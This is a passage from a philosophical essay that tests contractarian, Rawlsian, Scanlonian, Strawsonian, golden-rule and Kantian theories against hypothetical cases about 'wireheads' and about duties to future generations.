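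The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies that try to include those who can't contribute. Lawrence Becker proposes mutual insurance, in which everyone pays for care that anyone might need. This would protect wireheads if any of us might become one by accident, but people who knew their risk was low would want to pay less. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that dependent people contribute by helping to create a climate of trust, which makes everyone's agreements easier to enforce. A dependent person can choose to trust her carers despite the risk of neglect, but a wirehead that never thinks about us can't do that.

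Andrew Cohen suggests that contractors could give standing to others in their agreement. Bob might agree to cooperate with Jane only if she accepts duties to his dog, Rosko. If Jane then hurt Rosko, she would wrong the dog as well as Bob. A wirehead's sister could make the same demand on the wirehead's behalf. However, this requires contractors who care about someone besides themselves, which many contractarians don't want to assume. A wirehead that nobody loved would also get no standing this way.

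### Generations that never meet

Future people pose a similar problem on a much larger scale. *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (1999) explains that the present generation gains nothing by saving, and that future generations can't threaten earlier ones. The proviso doesn't seem to help in Case B either. Burning the fuel makes the wireheads worse off than if we had never lived, since the fuel would still be there for them. But saving some of it makes us worse off than if they were never going to live, since we could then burn it all, and the proviso allows us to avoid that loss.

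Gauthier replies that generations overlap. The old cooperate with the young, who will later cooperate with people younger still, so each generation has partners on both sides. But this cooperation lasts only while each generation has something to offer the one before it. The last ordinary people before the wireheads take over would gain nothing by leaving the wireheads fuel, because the wireheads won't look after them in old age. Self-interested bargainers would therefore pass the fuel down only as far as that last ordinary generation, which would burn it.

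Another reply is that we can repay one generation by helping another. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* calls this indirect reciprocity, in which A gives to B and B gives "back" to C. On this view, we inherited roads, medicines and institutions from people we can't repay, so we should provide for people who come later. The wireheads could be C even if they have nothing to offer us. Still, it isn't obvious that a gift we never asked for creates a debt, or that giving to someone else would settle it. The debt may also be too small. If our ancestors left us twenty barrels of fuel and the wireheads need fifty, repaying what we received would leave them thirty short, and a generation that inherited nothing wouldn't owe them any fuel at all.

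*Why We Need Future Generations* argues that people now living also benefit from future generations. In its economic model, expecting successors lets people maintain a forward-looking economy that preserves its capital, so it is rational for them to guarantee those successors enough to live on. The paper also considers a second model, in which future generations give meaning and value to much of what we do now, but finds it less successful.

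Wireheads seem unlikely to provide either benefit. A novelist who hopes to be read in two hundred years gets no comfort from knowing that wireheads will exist, and an investor will get little from people who want only electricity. If our duties depend on what successors do for us, we will owe more to those who share our interests, but we were looking for a reason to consider beings that don't.

People sometimes argue similarly that we have a selfish reason to honour wills, graves and long-term promises, even though the dead can no longer reward us. Most of us want our successors to respect our wishes, at least to some extent. They are more likely to do so if respecting earlier people's wishes is an established norm, which we can support by following it ourselves. Suppose our great-grandparents had left us a fuel reserve and asked us to pass half of it on. Honouring their request would make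 it a little more likely that others would honour ours.

This is a respectable reason, though probably a weak one. Our example may have little influence on people two centuries from now, and a well-drafted trust might do more. Past people also wanted things we think we should refuse, such as the persecution of gay people, so the norm can't be to do whatever they asked. Nor can it be to honour only the wishes we already share, because such a norm wouldn't protect our own wishes from successors who disagree with us. The most plausible version gives earlier wishes some weight, especially where honouring them costs little. In Case B, though, the wireheads won't care about our wishes whatever norm we leave behind, so we could benefit only through the generations in between. (Some decision theorists think that agents can have reason to cooperate even when neither can affect the other, but that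 is a different argument.)

Gentile (2026) observes in *Justice Across Generations* that reciprocity is central to current policy debates about how to share burdens and benefits. But reciprocity seems a poor foundation for duties to people who can't reciprocate. Reglitz argues in *The Practice Independence of Intergenerational Justice* that justice between generations must rest on people's legitimate interests and capacity for well-being, whatever practices they share with us. This gives the future wireheads a much more direct claim, provided they count as persons, but it gives up the idea that justice depends on exchange.

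### Rawls's original position

John Rawls wanted to keep the idea of an agreement without rewarding people for their bargaining power. He complained that an unconstrained bargain would give "to each according to his threat advantage". In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing principles for their society in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their class, talents and idea of a good life. John Harsanyi used a similar device to argue for utilitarianism, giving each chooser an equal chance of being anyone. Rawls thought the choosers would be more cautious, insisting on equal basic liberties and allowing economic inequalities only if these benefit the worst off and everyone has a fair opportunity to compete for the better positions.

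The veil deals well with the clash between the wirehead and the woman who loves ordinary life. Choosers behind it do not know their own tastes, so they cannot favour them. Because they might turn out to be either person, they would refuse both a rule that let others disconnect people for their own good and a rule that let others connect the woman.

All this assumes that a chooser might turn out to be a wirehead. Rawls thinks we owe justice to moral persons, meaning beings who have, or could develop, a conception of their own good and a sense of justice. A wirehead arguably has a conception of its own good, since it knows what it wants, but it lacks a sense of justice if it can't understand a fair rule and want to follow it. Rawls says we still have duties of compassion and humanity towards animals, which also lack a sense of justice, though these duties aren't part of his theory of justice.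 Wireheads without a sense of justice would then have roughly the standing Hume gave his weak creatures.

One could add representatives for wireheads and animals. The choosers have no prior moral beliefs, so they couldn't object that animals matter less, and a representative who might be speaking for a mouse would have no reason to settle for less than equality. Many people think that goes too far, and it also becomes hard to say why trees shouldn't have representatives. The veil prevents bias among those whom the choosers represent, but deciding whom they should represent requires some other view about which beings have standing.

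Rawls treats future people separately. The choosers know they all belong to one generation, but not which one. Earlier generations have already saved or failed to save, so selfish choosers could agree to save nothing. Rawls at first avoided this by assuming the choosers care about their descendants. That assumption might do little for the wireheads in Case B, whom many people would be sorry to have as descendants. He later required the choosers to pick a savings principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. This requirement doesn't depend on affection, so if the wireheads are moral persons, it could well oblige us to leave them some fuel.

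### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* uses the term for the theory in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon thinks an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it could be reasonably rejected by somebody who knows their own identity. To apply the test, we compare the burden a principle would place on each person with the burdens the alternatives would place on others, taken one person at a time, so a million small complaints can't together outweigh one large one. Derek Parfit's Kantian version of contractualism instead relies on principles that everyone could rationally choose.

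In Case A, each wirehead would lose everything it wants under a principle that allowed us to disconnect it, while we would lose almost nothing under a principle that forbade this. Scanlon doesn't count impersonal reasons, such as the complaint that wireheads make the universe uglier, as grounds for rejecting a principle. So it seems clear that the wireheads could reasonably reject the first principle and we couldn't reasonably reject the second.

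The answer in Case B depends on what we want the fuel for. If we would use it to heat swimming pools, the wireheads have a much stronger complaint than we do. If we need it to survive the winter, our complaint is at least as serious as theirs. The wireheads can't reject anything yet, but that doesn't matter because no actual vote is required. Their inability to help or harm us doesn't matter either, which is a considerable improvement on Gauthier's theory.

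Scanlon's test applies most directly to beings who can assess reasons, because only they could accept or reject a justification. For other beings, he discusses appointing trustees. An act would wrong a dog if a trustee acting for it could reasonably reject every principle that allowed the act. Scanlon doesn't clearly commit himself to this view. He also suggests that cruelty to animals may be a different kind of moral fault, outside what we owe to each other. We would still have reason to prevent an animal's pain.

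Elmore thinks Scanlon's account of whom we owe duties to is too narrow, and that trustees are not the best way to widen it. He argues that we owe duties to animals because they are the kinds of beings we can have relationships with, and because of the capacities that make those relationships possible. This argument works well for dogs, but it may work less well for a wirehead. A wirehead could be incapable of friendship yet capable of great pleasure, and a trustee could still speak for it.

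But it isn't clear what the trustee should say. If she goes by the wirehead's preferences, she will reject any principle that allows us to switch off the current. If she goes by what she thinks is good for it, and she believes that a good life requires friendship and knowledge, she may accept such a principle. Human guardians face a milder form of this problem when they overrule a child, but the wirehead, unlike the child, won't grow up and form a considered opinion. Trustees can bring the wirehead into the agreement, but that doesn't settle whether its preferences or its supposed good should guide us.

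Another objection is that trustees don't belong in the theory at all. If rational agents construct morality for rational agents, and we obey it because we want to justify ourselves to them, it seems arbitrary to represent beings who could never understand the justification. Defenders can reply that a principle may protect beings who aren't among those who must accept it, just as child protection laws protect children even though only adults can vote on them.

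I think this answer works for Scanlon partly because people can want to justify their conduct on behalf of a child as well as to an adult. It doesn't work for Gauthier, who limits protection to contributors because a self-interested person gains nothing by protecting anyone else. A contractarian who rejects that reason can protect the wireheads, but needs another answer to the sceptic.

### Holding one another responsible

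In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson describes a different kind of moral community, whose members are those we can properly blame. If you think someone trod on your hand out of malice, you resent it, but your resentment fades when you learn that he was pushed. *Once More to the Limits of Evil* credits Strawson with the insight that emotions such as resentment, indignation and guilt are one way we hold each other responsible. We tend to suspend these emotions towards small children and people with severe delusions, whom we try to manage or help instead.

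Gary Watson's "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987) treats blame as a form of moral address, a demand made of someone who can understand it. His main example is Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California after a childhood of terrible abuse. If moral address requires some shared values, we may be unable to morally address a person who rejects all of ours. Robert H. Wallace describes the disturbing consequence that extreme evil would then exempt people from responsibility.

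*Moral Responsibility and Evil* deals with this using a distinction Watson drew later, between attributability and answerability. A cruel act is attributable to someone if it expresses what he values. He is answerable for it if others can properly demand that he respond to them. Harris's cruelty could be attributable to him even if demanding an answer from him had become pointless.

Understanding a demand is different from accepting it. A swindler may reject honesty and still understand what his victims are complaining about, since he relies on that understanding to deceive them. We can address him morally, even if he laughs at us. The case is more difficult when someone can't grasp that other people's suffering gives anyone a reason to do anything. Whether Harris was like the swindler or like this second person depends partly on his psychology, and the extremity of his crimes doesn't settle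 the question.

The same distinction applies to contented wireheads, though they aren't evil. Suppose one diverts its neighbour's current to increase its own. If it understands why the neighbour objects, we can hold it responsible, however little it cares about anything else we value. If it can't understand, we should protect the neighbour without holding the wirehead responsible. Either way, the neighbour keeps its protection even if it can't complain. We feel indignation on behalf of others, so we can feel it for a wirehead that has no concept of being wronged. In Case A, a bystander could be indignant at us for pulling the plug.

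In Case B, the wireheads might one day resent us for having burned their fuel. Hume would say that we will never feel the effects of their resentment. For Strawson, it could still be justified, depending on whether we showed them proper regard when we made the choice.

A wirehead that can follow an argument might still find most of our moral vocabulary baffling. We couldn't appeal to family or dignity when asking it to leave its neighbour's current alone, but we could ask how it would like its own current cut, which it would understand very well.

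## The golden rule among people who want different things

Asking "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" works on a wirehead that steals its neighbour's current, because the thief and the victim want the same thing. It fails on a wirehead that plans to connect an unwilling person to the wire, because the wirehead could honestly answer that it would like that very much.

In the Gospels of Matthew and Luke, Jesus states the golden rule in its positive form, "do to others as you would have them do to you". Confucius and the rabbi Hillel both taught versions of the negative form, "do not do to others what you would not have them do to you". Although the negative form seems more modest because it only requires people to hold back, Tapper, in *What Is Wrong with the Golden Rule?*, agrees with Harry Gensler, who wrote a book-length defence of the rule, that the distinction is empty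 because we can always turn one form into the other. A duty to feed the hungry, for instance, is also a duty not to leave them hungry.

### Different tastes

George Bernard Shaw made the best-known objection in *Man and Superman* (1903), where he advised readers not to do to others as they would have others do to them, because "Their tastes may not be the same." In the mild version, which Tapper takes from Gensler, a host who loves broccoli serves it to guests who can't stand it. In the serious version, a masochist hurts other people because he would like them to hurt him.

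Like the woman and the wirehead at the outset, the host and the masochist apply the literal rule correctly when they consult only their own wishes. Tapper points out that the rule still works wherever people's values and tastes agree, so the objection is limited.

If the people who could convert the woman in Case D are themselves wireheads, the positive rule requires them to connect her. In the reverse case, a man has thought about the wire for years and decided he wants it, and the woman could stop him. She wants others to keep her off the wire, so the rule requires her to keep him off it too.

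The negative form of the rule does little better, because it permits each side to impose on the other where the positive form required it. Wireheads don't mind being connected, so the rule lets them connect the woman, and she doesn't mind being kept off the wire, so it lets her keep the man off it. If Gensler is right that the two forms are equivalent, the obligation returns, because wireheads would hate to be left without current and so must not leave her without it.

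Gensler answers the masochist objection by excluding "flawed desires". According to Tapper, these include immoral desires, psychologically unhealthy ones and ones based on false information. This may resolve the masochist's case, but it requires a standard of psychological health that both parties accept. The woman thinks wanting only the wire is about as unhealthy as a desire can get, and a wirehead may think the same of her attachment to a life full of disappointments.

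### Marcus Singer's general reading

Singer (1963), in *The Golden Rule*, complained that philosophers had written remarkably little about the rule, and that most of it was false, trite or misleading. (This is Marcus Singer, not the Peter Singer who wrote *Animal Liberation*.) In his revised version, the rule requires us to take account of other people's wishes, because that is how most of us want them to treat us. We want them to consider our wishes, which may differ from theirs, rather than give us the particular things they like. In a passage that Gould quotes in *Clarifying Singer's Golden Rule*, Singer describes this as "respecting, but not necessarily acceding to" what others want.

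The host who loves broccoli can now follow the golden rule without difficulty. He wants other hosts to serve him food he enjoys, so he should find out what his guests enjoy. The masochist wants other people to consider his unusual tastes, so he must consider their ordinary ones.

The general reading needs a justification, because the same act fits many descriptions. A wirehead that connects the woman could describe its act as "giving someone the current", which it would welcome, or as "doing to someone the thing she most dreads", which it would not. The literal rule gives it no reason to prefer the second description. Jeffrey Wattles, whom Taylor quotes in *The Golden Rule*, suggests choosing by applying the rule to our own interpretation of it, asking whether we would want others to treat us according to the rule as we read it. The literal reading sets the woman and the wirehead against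 each other, so neither can want the other to use it.

This argument doesn't depend on whether either side can harm the other. A wirehead protected by an army might be certain that nobody will ever unplug it, but it still wouldn't want anyone to. Hume's weak creatures, who could never make us feel their resentment, would therefore get the same consideration as everyone else.

On the general reading, the wireheads must not connect the woman, and she must not seize the man's electrode. She can still try to talk him out of it, and she can refuse to pay for the operation, since respecting a wish doesn't always mean carrying it out.

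It can be unclear which general desire should guide us. Understanding Humanism, an educational website, also recommends looking past specific likes and dislikes, and it lists several desires that many people share, including the desires to be happy and to have others take our wishes into account. These two desires are usually compatible in everyday life, but they conflict in Case D, because the wireheads can say that they are giving the woman the happiness everyone wants and that she is mistaken about how to get it.

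The wish for respect should take priority here, for the same reason that led us to the general reading. A reformer who is certain that real happiness requires friendship might unplug wireheads to give them a chance at it. The wireheads wouldn't want her to override their wishes in the name of happiness, so they can't consistently override hers. When people disagree this deeply about what happiness is, "make people happy" isn't a neutral rule, because each side would again be imposing its own tastes.

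### The platinum rule

A simpler repair, usually called the platinum rule, is to treat others as they want you to treat them. ACOFP's *platinum rule upgrading the golden rule for today society* (2021), from an American association of osteopathic family physicians, objects that the golden rule assumes others value what we value, which is often untrue in a diverse population. Walker and Walker point out in *The Golden Rule Revisited* that Marcus Singer had discussed the same formula in 1963, before it was called the platinum rule, as the "inversion" of the golden rule.

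Under the platinum rule, the wireheads must leave the woman alone, and she must let the man have his wire. These look like Singer's answers, but the platinum rule requires more. If the man wants her to buy the electrode and sit with him while he recovers from surgery, she must do that too, because only the other person's wishes count.

Walker and Walker note that the inversion, taken at face value, would require us to give our property to anyone who asked for it, or even to become their slave. But they think it may be the better formula in medicine. If a patient has to decide whether to withdraw life support, the patient's wishes matter, not what the doctor would want in the same situation. The formula is plausible there partly because the decision is mainly about the patient's own life. The man's choice to go onto the wire may be similar, at least if nobody depends on him, but it would be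 quite different if he wanted the town's electricity supply.

### Gewirth's rational version

Alan Gewirth's "The Golden Rule Rationalized" (1978) takes a different approach. Instead of starting from what people happen to want, Gewirth starts from what they must want if they are to act at all. Whatever our purposes are, we need freedom and well-being to pursue them. These cover such things as life, health, food, freedom of action and enough mental balance to turn wishes into behaviour. The argument, part of which Pomona College (2019) sets out in course notes on ethical theory, goes roughly like this:

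1. When I act, I act for a purpose that I think worth pursuing.
2. I can't pursue any purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must have them.
3. So I must claim a right to them. If I denied this, I would be accepting that others may take them away and that I may therefore go without, which conflicts with step 2.
4. I must claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes. If I claimed it only because I was, say, an American, I would be admitting that without that fact I would have no right, which conflicts with step 3.
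5. So every agent with purposes has the same right, and I must respect theirs as well as claim my own.

The masochist loses his excuse, because not every agent needs pain. Connecting the woman would also violate her freedom, however happy it made her. Stopping the man would interfere with his freedom, but the wire might destroy the mental balance he needs to act at all. His case depends on whether he can give up his own right to well-being, which the five steps don't determine.

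Step 3 is the weakest. Someone can need a thing for everything they do and still accept that other people have no duty to leave them with it. A shipwrecked man who needs the only lifebelt may not think the other passengers would wrong him by taking it. The "must" in step 2 is about what he needs, and the "may" in step 3 is about what others are permitted to do, so the two don't obviously conflict.

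Another problem is that a contented wirehead, which needs only electricity for its one purpose, might claim a right to electricity and take no interest in freedom. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) asks more generally why prudent agents should claim goods that all agents need rather than goods for their own particular purposes. It answers that Gewirth's idea of prudence requires agents to identify with the role of an agent in general. That is convincing for people whose purposes may change, since they don't know what they will need next year, but less so for a wirehead that expects to want the same thing forever.

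### Gensler's consistency test

Gensler's version is that we should treat others only as we would consent to being treated in the same situation. *Understanding the Golden Rule*, an online course adapted from his book, explains that the situation includes the other person's likes and dislikes. In Gensler's story, a monkey pulls a fish out of the water because it wouldn't want to be in there itself. The monkey imagines being in the fish's place but doesn't consider that the fish needs water to breathe.

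Derek Parfit, whom Walker and Walker discuss, gives the human example of a white hotel owner who turns black guests away and says he would accept black owners turning white guests away from their hotels. To make the right exchange, he has to imagine instead being black in a country where most hotels exclude black people, or being white in one where black people own most of the hotels and exclude white people.

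*The Golden Rule* (McCullough, 2019) describes Gensler's KITA procedure. We first get to know the facts, then imagine ourselves on the receiving end, then test whether our action is consistent with how we would want to be treated there, and only then act. The test prohibits doing something to another person while being unwilling to have it done to us in the same situation. It doesn't directly identify which acts are right or wrong, and we can remove the inconsistency by changing either the act or the attitude.

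This matters a good deal in Case D, because the test concerns whether we are willing now for others to treat us a certain way in an imagined situation, not what we would want if we were in it. Gensler needs this feature to deal with cases like the drug addict who begs a friend to steal pills for her. If the friend were addicted, he would want the pills too. But he isn't willing now for people to supply him if he ever became an addict, so he can refuse her.

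The woman can reason in the same way about the man who wants the wire. She may hope that her friends would stop her if she ever came to want it, and if so, she can consistently stop him. But the wireheads can use the argument too. A wirehead can imagine being someone who dreads the wire and still be willing now for others to connect it in that situation, even if it would be screaming, so it also passes the test. R. M. Hare argued that nobody who fully grasped what the dread was like could stay willing, but that is a further claim about what knowing another's desires involves.

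The present-attitude wording lets a sufficiently determined wirehead connect the woman, but McCullough words the test differently. On his wording, we consider how we would desire others to treat us if we shared the other person's beliefs and desires. A wirehead that shared the woman's desires would want others to leave it alone, so it may not connect her. But a friend who shared the addict's desires would want the pills, so McCullough's wording gives the addict what she asks for, much as the platinum rule does.

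Critics also doubt that we can imagine another person's position accurately. You would get something wrong if you kept any of your own reactions, but if you had all of the woman's experiences and reacted exactly as she does, you would be her. This is a fair objection to demanding perfect accuracy, but a wirehead can learn that she dreads the wire without imagining her whole inner life, because she can tell it.

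The versions compare as follows on the two sides of Case D.

| Version | May the woman keep the man off the wire he wants? | May wireheads connect the unwilling woman? |
|---|---|---|
| Literal, positive | She must | They must |
| Literal, negative | Yes | Yes |
| Singer's general reading | No, but she needn't help him | No |
| Platinum rule | No, and she must help if he wants her to | No |
| Gewirth's rational version | Unclear if the wire would end his agency | No |
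| Gensler, present attitude | Only if she is willing now for others to do it to her if she wanted the wire | Only if they are willing now for others to do it to them if they dreaded the wire |

### Criminals, debts and conflicting wishes

Kant complained that a criminal could use the golden rule to argue with the judge, who wouldn't want to go to prison either. Walker and Walker reply that the judge can say she wouldn't want to go to prison unless she had committed a crime. That reply works if it is true of her, but a judge who knew she would want to escape punishment even if guilty would have no answer on the literal reading of the rule.

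The criminal does best under the platinum rule, since he wants to go free and the rule requires the judge to treat him as he wants. Under Singer's version, the judge must consider his wish but needn't grant it, because she must also consider his victims and those he might harm next. This is sensible, though it isn't clear how much the rule helps her decide, since she must already know what counts as a fair sentence. Tapper cites the nineteenth-century archbishop Richard Whately, who thought we couldn't apply the rule properly unless we already had some idea of justice.

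Gould makes a similar objection to Singer. He thinks the rule encourages us to do right but doesn't define "right", so people take the definition from the customs of their own society. Writing when the United States was racially segregated, he mentions three Christian churches in one southern city that disagreed about segregation, although their religion teaches the golden rule. One held that segregation was ethical, another that it was unethical, and the third that it was neither. He concludes that the rule gives us an attitude for approaching moral problems but not a method for solving them.

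That may be too pessimistic, since Singer's version does rule some things out. In Case D, the woman would lose the life she loves, while the wireheads would lose nothing by leaving her alone. We can see that connecting her shows no respect for her wishes, even without a complete definition of "right". Gould's objection is stronger when both sides have something important at stake.

Conflicts among the recipients are a problem of this kind. Suppose the man's daughter begs the woman to keep him off the wire. The platinum rule now requires her to do what each of them wants, and she can't do both. Singer's version avoids the contradiction because she only has to take account of each wish, but it gives her no way to weigh them. Limits on what others may demand are easier to find. Gensler calls it the "doormat fallacy" to think that the golden rule requires us to do whatever people ask. We may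 refuse an unreasonable request if we are willing for others to refuse us in similar circumstances. The woman can therefore decline to give the man her house to pay for his electricity.

Tapper also raises an objection about debts. Suppose you owe someone $100, but you are carefree and wouldn't mind if people never repaid you. The golden rule then seems to imply that you needn't repay the money. Tapper thinks this defeats even Gensler's modified rule, because a carefree attitude to money isn't a flawed desire. But if the situation includes the other person's likes and dislikes, you have to imagine being a creditor who does want the money back. Singer's version also gives the right result, since your creditor's wishes matter even if you wouldn't share them. Tapper's stronger point is that you should repay a debt because you owe it, whatever anyone would wish in your place. The rule may lead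 us to the right act here without explaining why it is right.

He also objects that this route is roundabout, because if you can see that someone needs help, it adds nothing to consider whether you would want help yourself. That is often true when the need is obvious. But it isn't obvious to a wirehead that it should care about the woman's wish to stay off the wire, which it thinks foolish. It can find a reason it might otherwise miss by remembering that it wants others to leave its current on, even though they think its wishes foolish.

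### Kowalik's defence of the unrepaired rule

Kowalik thinks in *The Golden Rule as It Ought to Be* that most of these repairs are a mistake. In his view, philosophers have tried to improve the rule by replacing it with something like an instruction to do what is objectively right and be perfectly rational. People who could follow that instruction wouldn't need the golden rule, which is useful because imperfect people can apply it with the muddled desires they actually have.

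Kowalik's theoretical argument claims that nobody can have an identity purely in terms of themselves. To exist as a person, I have to understand myself as one individual among others of the same kind, who understand themselves partly through their relation to me. So if I deny that something essential to us both, such as conscious rational agency, has value in you, I undermine its value in me. Kowalik says that people who violate the golden rule become less real to themselves. This is hard to believe of a successful swindler, who knows that his victims are persons and seems to have a robust sense of his own existence. The argument also leaves out any wirehead that can't reason, since it covers only conscious rational agents.

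The practical part of Kowalik's defence, which treats the rule as a way of learning, is better. We act on what we want, run into what others want, and gradually adjust our idea of what we ought to want. A host who serves broccoli and sees that his guests dislike it will probably ask them next time, and may arrive at Singer's version on his own. Stopping to think about how we would like others to treat us can also restrain an angry impulse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* similarly suggests that the rule's greater role may be psychological, because it alerts us to our everyday self-absorption.

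However, this kind of learning works only if the other person keeps objecting. If the woman keeps the man off the wire, he can go on complaining until she reconsiders. But if the wireheads connect her, she will stop objecting and thank them, and they will conclude that they were right. People who follow the literal rule can't discover their mistake in Case D, because the only person who would have pointed it out no longer objects. We need a version of the rule that forbids the act beforehand.

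From here on, "the golden rule" therefore means Singer's version: give other people's wishes the consideration you would want them to give yours if they didn't share your wishes. This assumes that everyone wants such consideration. A wirehead that sincerely wanted others to force the current on it, even if it came to dread the wire, could reject that assumption, just as it could pass Gensler's test.

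## Kant's universal law and the agent who wills something else

An agent with strange enough wants can pass a test that starts from what the agent wants. Immanuel Kant looked for a test that would bind every rational being, whatever it wanted. In a footnote to *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he calls the golden rule trivial and gives three reasons why it can't be the basis of duty. The rule contains no duties to oneself. It can't support a duty to help others, because many people would gladly go without help if that excused them from giving any. And it lets a criminal argue with the judge, as we saw in the last section.

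The first reason applies to the man who wants the wire. If he connects himself and affects nobody else, the golden rule gives him no guidance, but Kant would think the man might be wronging himself. The second reason is awkward for Kant, because the person who would gladly go without help is also a problem for Kant's own test.

### The test in steps

Philosophers call this test the Formula of Universal Law. It allows us to act only on maxims that we can at the same time will to become universal laws. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, such as "When I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to pay it back." The test has four steps:

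1. State the maxim.
2. Imagine that everyone in the same circumstances acts on it, as if by a law of nature.
3. Ask whether that world is conceivable. If it isn't, the maxim leads to a contradiction in conception.
4. If it is, ask whether you could will that world without conflicting with something else you will. If you couldn't, the maxim leads to a contradiction in the will.

The lying promise fails at the third step. If everyone who needed money made such promises, nobody would believe them and lenders would laugh at anyone who made one, so the borrower would be relying on a practice that his own law had made impossible.

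Kant's example for the fourth step is a prosperous man who sees others struggling and decides that their troubles have nothing to do with him. Kant admits that the human race could survive if such indifference were a universal law, perhaps better than it does when people chatter about sympathy and then cheat each other. But the man can't will this law, because he may one day need sympathy himself, and under his own law he could have no hope of receiving it. Kant thinks that maxims which fail at the third step violate strict duties, while those that fail only at the fourth violate wider duties, which leave us some choice about how to fulfil them.

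On the influential reading in Korsgaard (1985), *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, both steps depend on what the agent wants, not only the fourth. The contradiction at each step is practical, meaning that the agent wills a world in which his own purpose would fail. As *About the Groundwork* explains, the lying promiser thwarts a purpose he merely happens to have, getting the money, while the man who refuses to help thwarts one he necessarily has, his own happiness. Someone who made false promises because he enjoyed hearing lenders laugh would get what he wanted in a world where everyone made them, since lenders would laugh at such promises. The fourth step therefore needs a claim about what every rational agent wants, and the test is only as reliable as that claim.

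The third step has a different weakness. Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, imagines a German civilian who lies to the police to help Jews escape. The lie works only because most people don't tell such lies, so it fails Kant's test in the same way as the false promise. Kant might have accepted this result, since he condemned lying even to a would-be murderer, but the lie is clearly justified.

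### The man who refuses all help

Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, describes two people who seem able to will a world without mutual help. The first is so independent, and so unwilling to owe anyone anything, that he would endure any hardship rather than accept aid. If such a man is possible, Kant can't know in advance of experience that everyone in need wants help. The second is a strong man who would want help in a crisis but calculates that he and people like him have more to gain from general selfishness, because benevolence would bring them more trouble than profit.

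The Kantian reply appeals to something that these men supposedly will whatever their tastes. Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, argues that a rational being with limited powers necessarily wills the means to its ends. We can't predict what our ends will be. As Kant says, a person who wishes for wealth may get worry and envy with it, and one who wishes for a long life may get a long misery. So such a being wills in general to have the means to whatever it comes to want, and those means may include other people's help. Kleingeld stresses that the objection is that the man would be willing two incompatible things at once, not that a world without help would be imprudent.

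Kleingeld also considers the maxim of neither giving nor accepting help, and suggests that it is irrational because the person sets ends while rejecting the means those ends require. This argument works against an injured climber who wants to get home but won't let anyone carry him. Sidgwick's independent man, though, can give up the end. If he would rather stay on the mountain than owe his life to a stranger, he doesn't will to get home by any means necessary. Kant says that we can always escape a rule about means by abandoning the aim it serves. Kleingeld adds that someone who put his independence above his moral duties would probably have what Kant calls a passion, a form of evil. But the test is supposed to establish those duties, so we can't assume them here.

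The strong man is also hard to refute. He does will the means to his future ends, but a law of mutual help would take away some of those means, since he would have to spend time and money on others. If losing any possible means were enough for a contradiction, he couldn't will either this law or one under which nobody helps. A Kantian can reply that the duty to help is a wide one, so the strong man may keep what he needs. This makes mutual help easier to will, but it doesn't show that he must will it.

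Wireheads are less self-sufficient than either man. Even a wirehead that knows exactly what it will want tomorrow can't be sure its generator will still be running, so it has good reason to reject a law under which nobody helps anyone.

Parfit shows that the problem extends far beyond a few people with unusual personalities. Under Kant's formula, we ask "What if everyone did that?" rather than "What if they did that to me?", and a powerful group may know that nobody will ever do to them what they do to others. Men who treat women as inferior could will that all men continue to do so. The rich could will that rich and poor give each other nothing, because the poor have nothing to give them anyway. In Case A, we could likewise will a law that lets the strong take what they like from the weak, because the wireheads could never take anything from us. The golden rule does better here, because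 it requires us to imagine being the ones who lose the current.

The formula does have an advantage over the golden rule when many people each do a little harm, as with pollution or overfishing. One boat's catch may not noticeably affect anyone, but none of us could will that every boat takes as much as it can, because we would all lose the fish. Burning the fuel in Case B looks similar, except that the whole loss falls on people two centuries away. We could will that everyone alive today burns it, but it would be harder to will that every generation does, because our predecessors might then have left us none.

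### Willing the wire for everyone

Suppose a wirehead adopts the maxim "Connect everyone to the wire." If everyone acted on it, there would soon be nobody left to connect, which isn't the kind of contradiction Kant had in mind. Parfit endorses Korsgaard's answer to a similar puzzle about giving to the poor, that if universal giving abolished poverty, the maxim would have achieved its aim. In Case A, machines also prevent the collapse that might follow if nobody grew food. So the maxim passes the third step, at least if the machines work well.

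One might object that pleasure has a natural purpose, which is to guide living creatures towards what they need. Kant argues in this way against suicide to escape suffering. He says that a system of nature would contradict itself if the feeling meant to make us preserve life led us by law to destroy it. Korsgaard rejects readings of the test that rely on natural purposes, but Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that she misunderstands their role for Kant. Even if Stapleford is right, the wire in Case A doesn't destroy life. It is more like Kant's example of a comfortable man who lets his talents rust and devotes himself to enjoyment. Kant unkindly supposes that the South Sea Islanders live like this, and he concedes that nature could continue under such a law.

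Kant still thinks the comfortable man can't will that everyone neglect their talents, because a rational being necessarily wills the development of all its abilities, which are useful for all sorts of possible aims. But the wirehead can answer that it has no other possible aims, and that the current will prevent it from ever acquiring any. Kleingeld's argument depends on our being unable to predict our ends, and the wire removes that uncertainty. The wirehead still needs the means to keep the current on, but that gives it a reason to want someone to be able to maintain the equipment, not to develop its own abilities.

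We can't will the same maxim, because life on the wire would end nearly everything we care about. We could will the opposite maxim, "Take everyone off the wire", but the wirehead couldn't. If both sides consult only the ends they already have, Kant's test produces the same clash as the literal golden rule. Kleingeld says that Kant's test, unlike the golden rule, should give the same result whoever performs it. For that to be true here, something other than the agent's present ends has to determine the result.

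Wilson, in *Moral Health, Moral Prosperity, & Universalization in Kant's Ethics*, argues that we must be able to regard our maxims as universal laws consistent with the integrity and effective exercise of rational agency. If the wirehead's electric current destroys the ability to reason and set ends, a law connecting everyone to it fails this requirement, for the wirehead as much as for us. Kleingeld treats killing in a similar way. A person who wills a universal law permitting killing wills that others may annihilate his will, while also willing the means to his future ends. A current that left someone alive and delighted but unable to choose anything would also annihilate the will.

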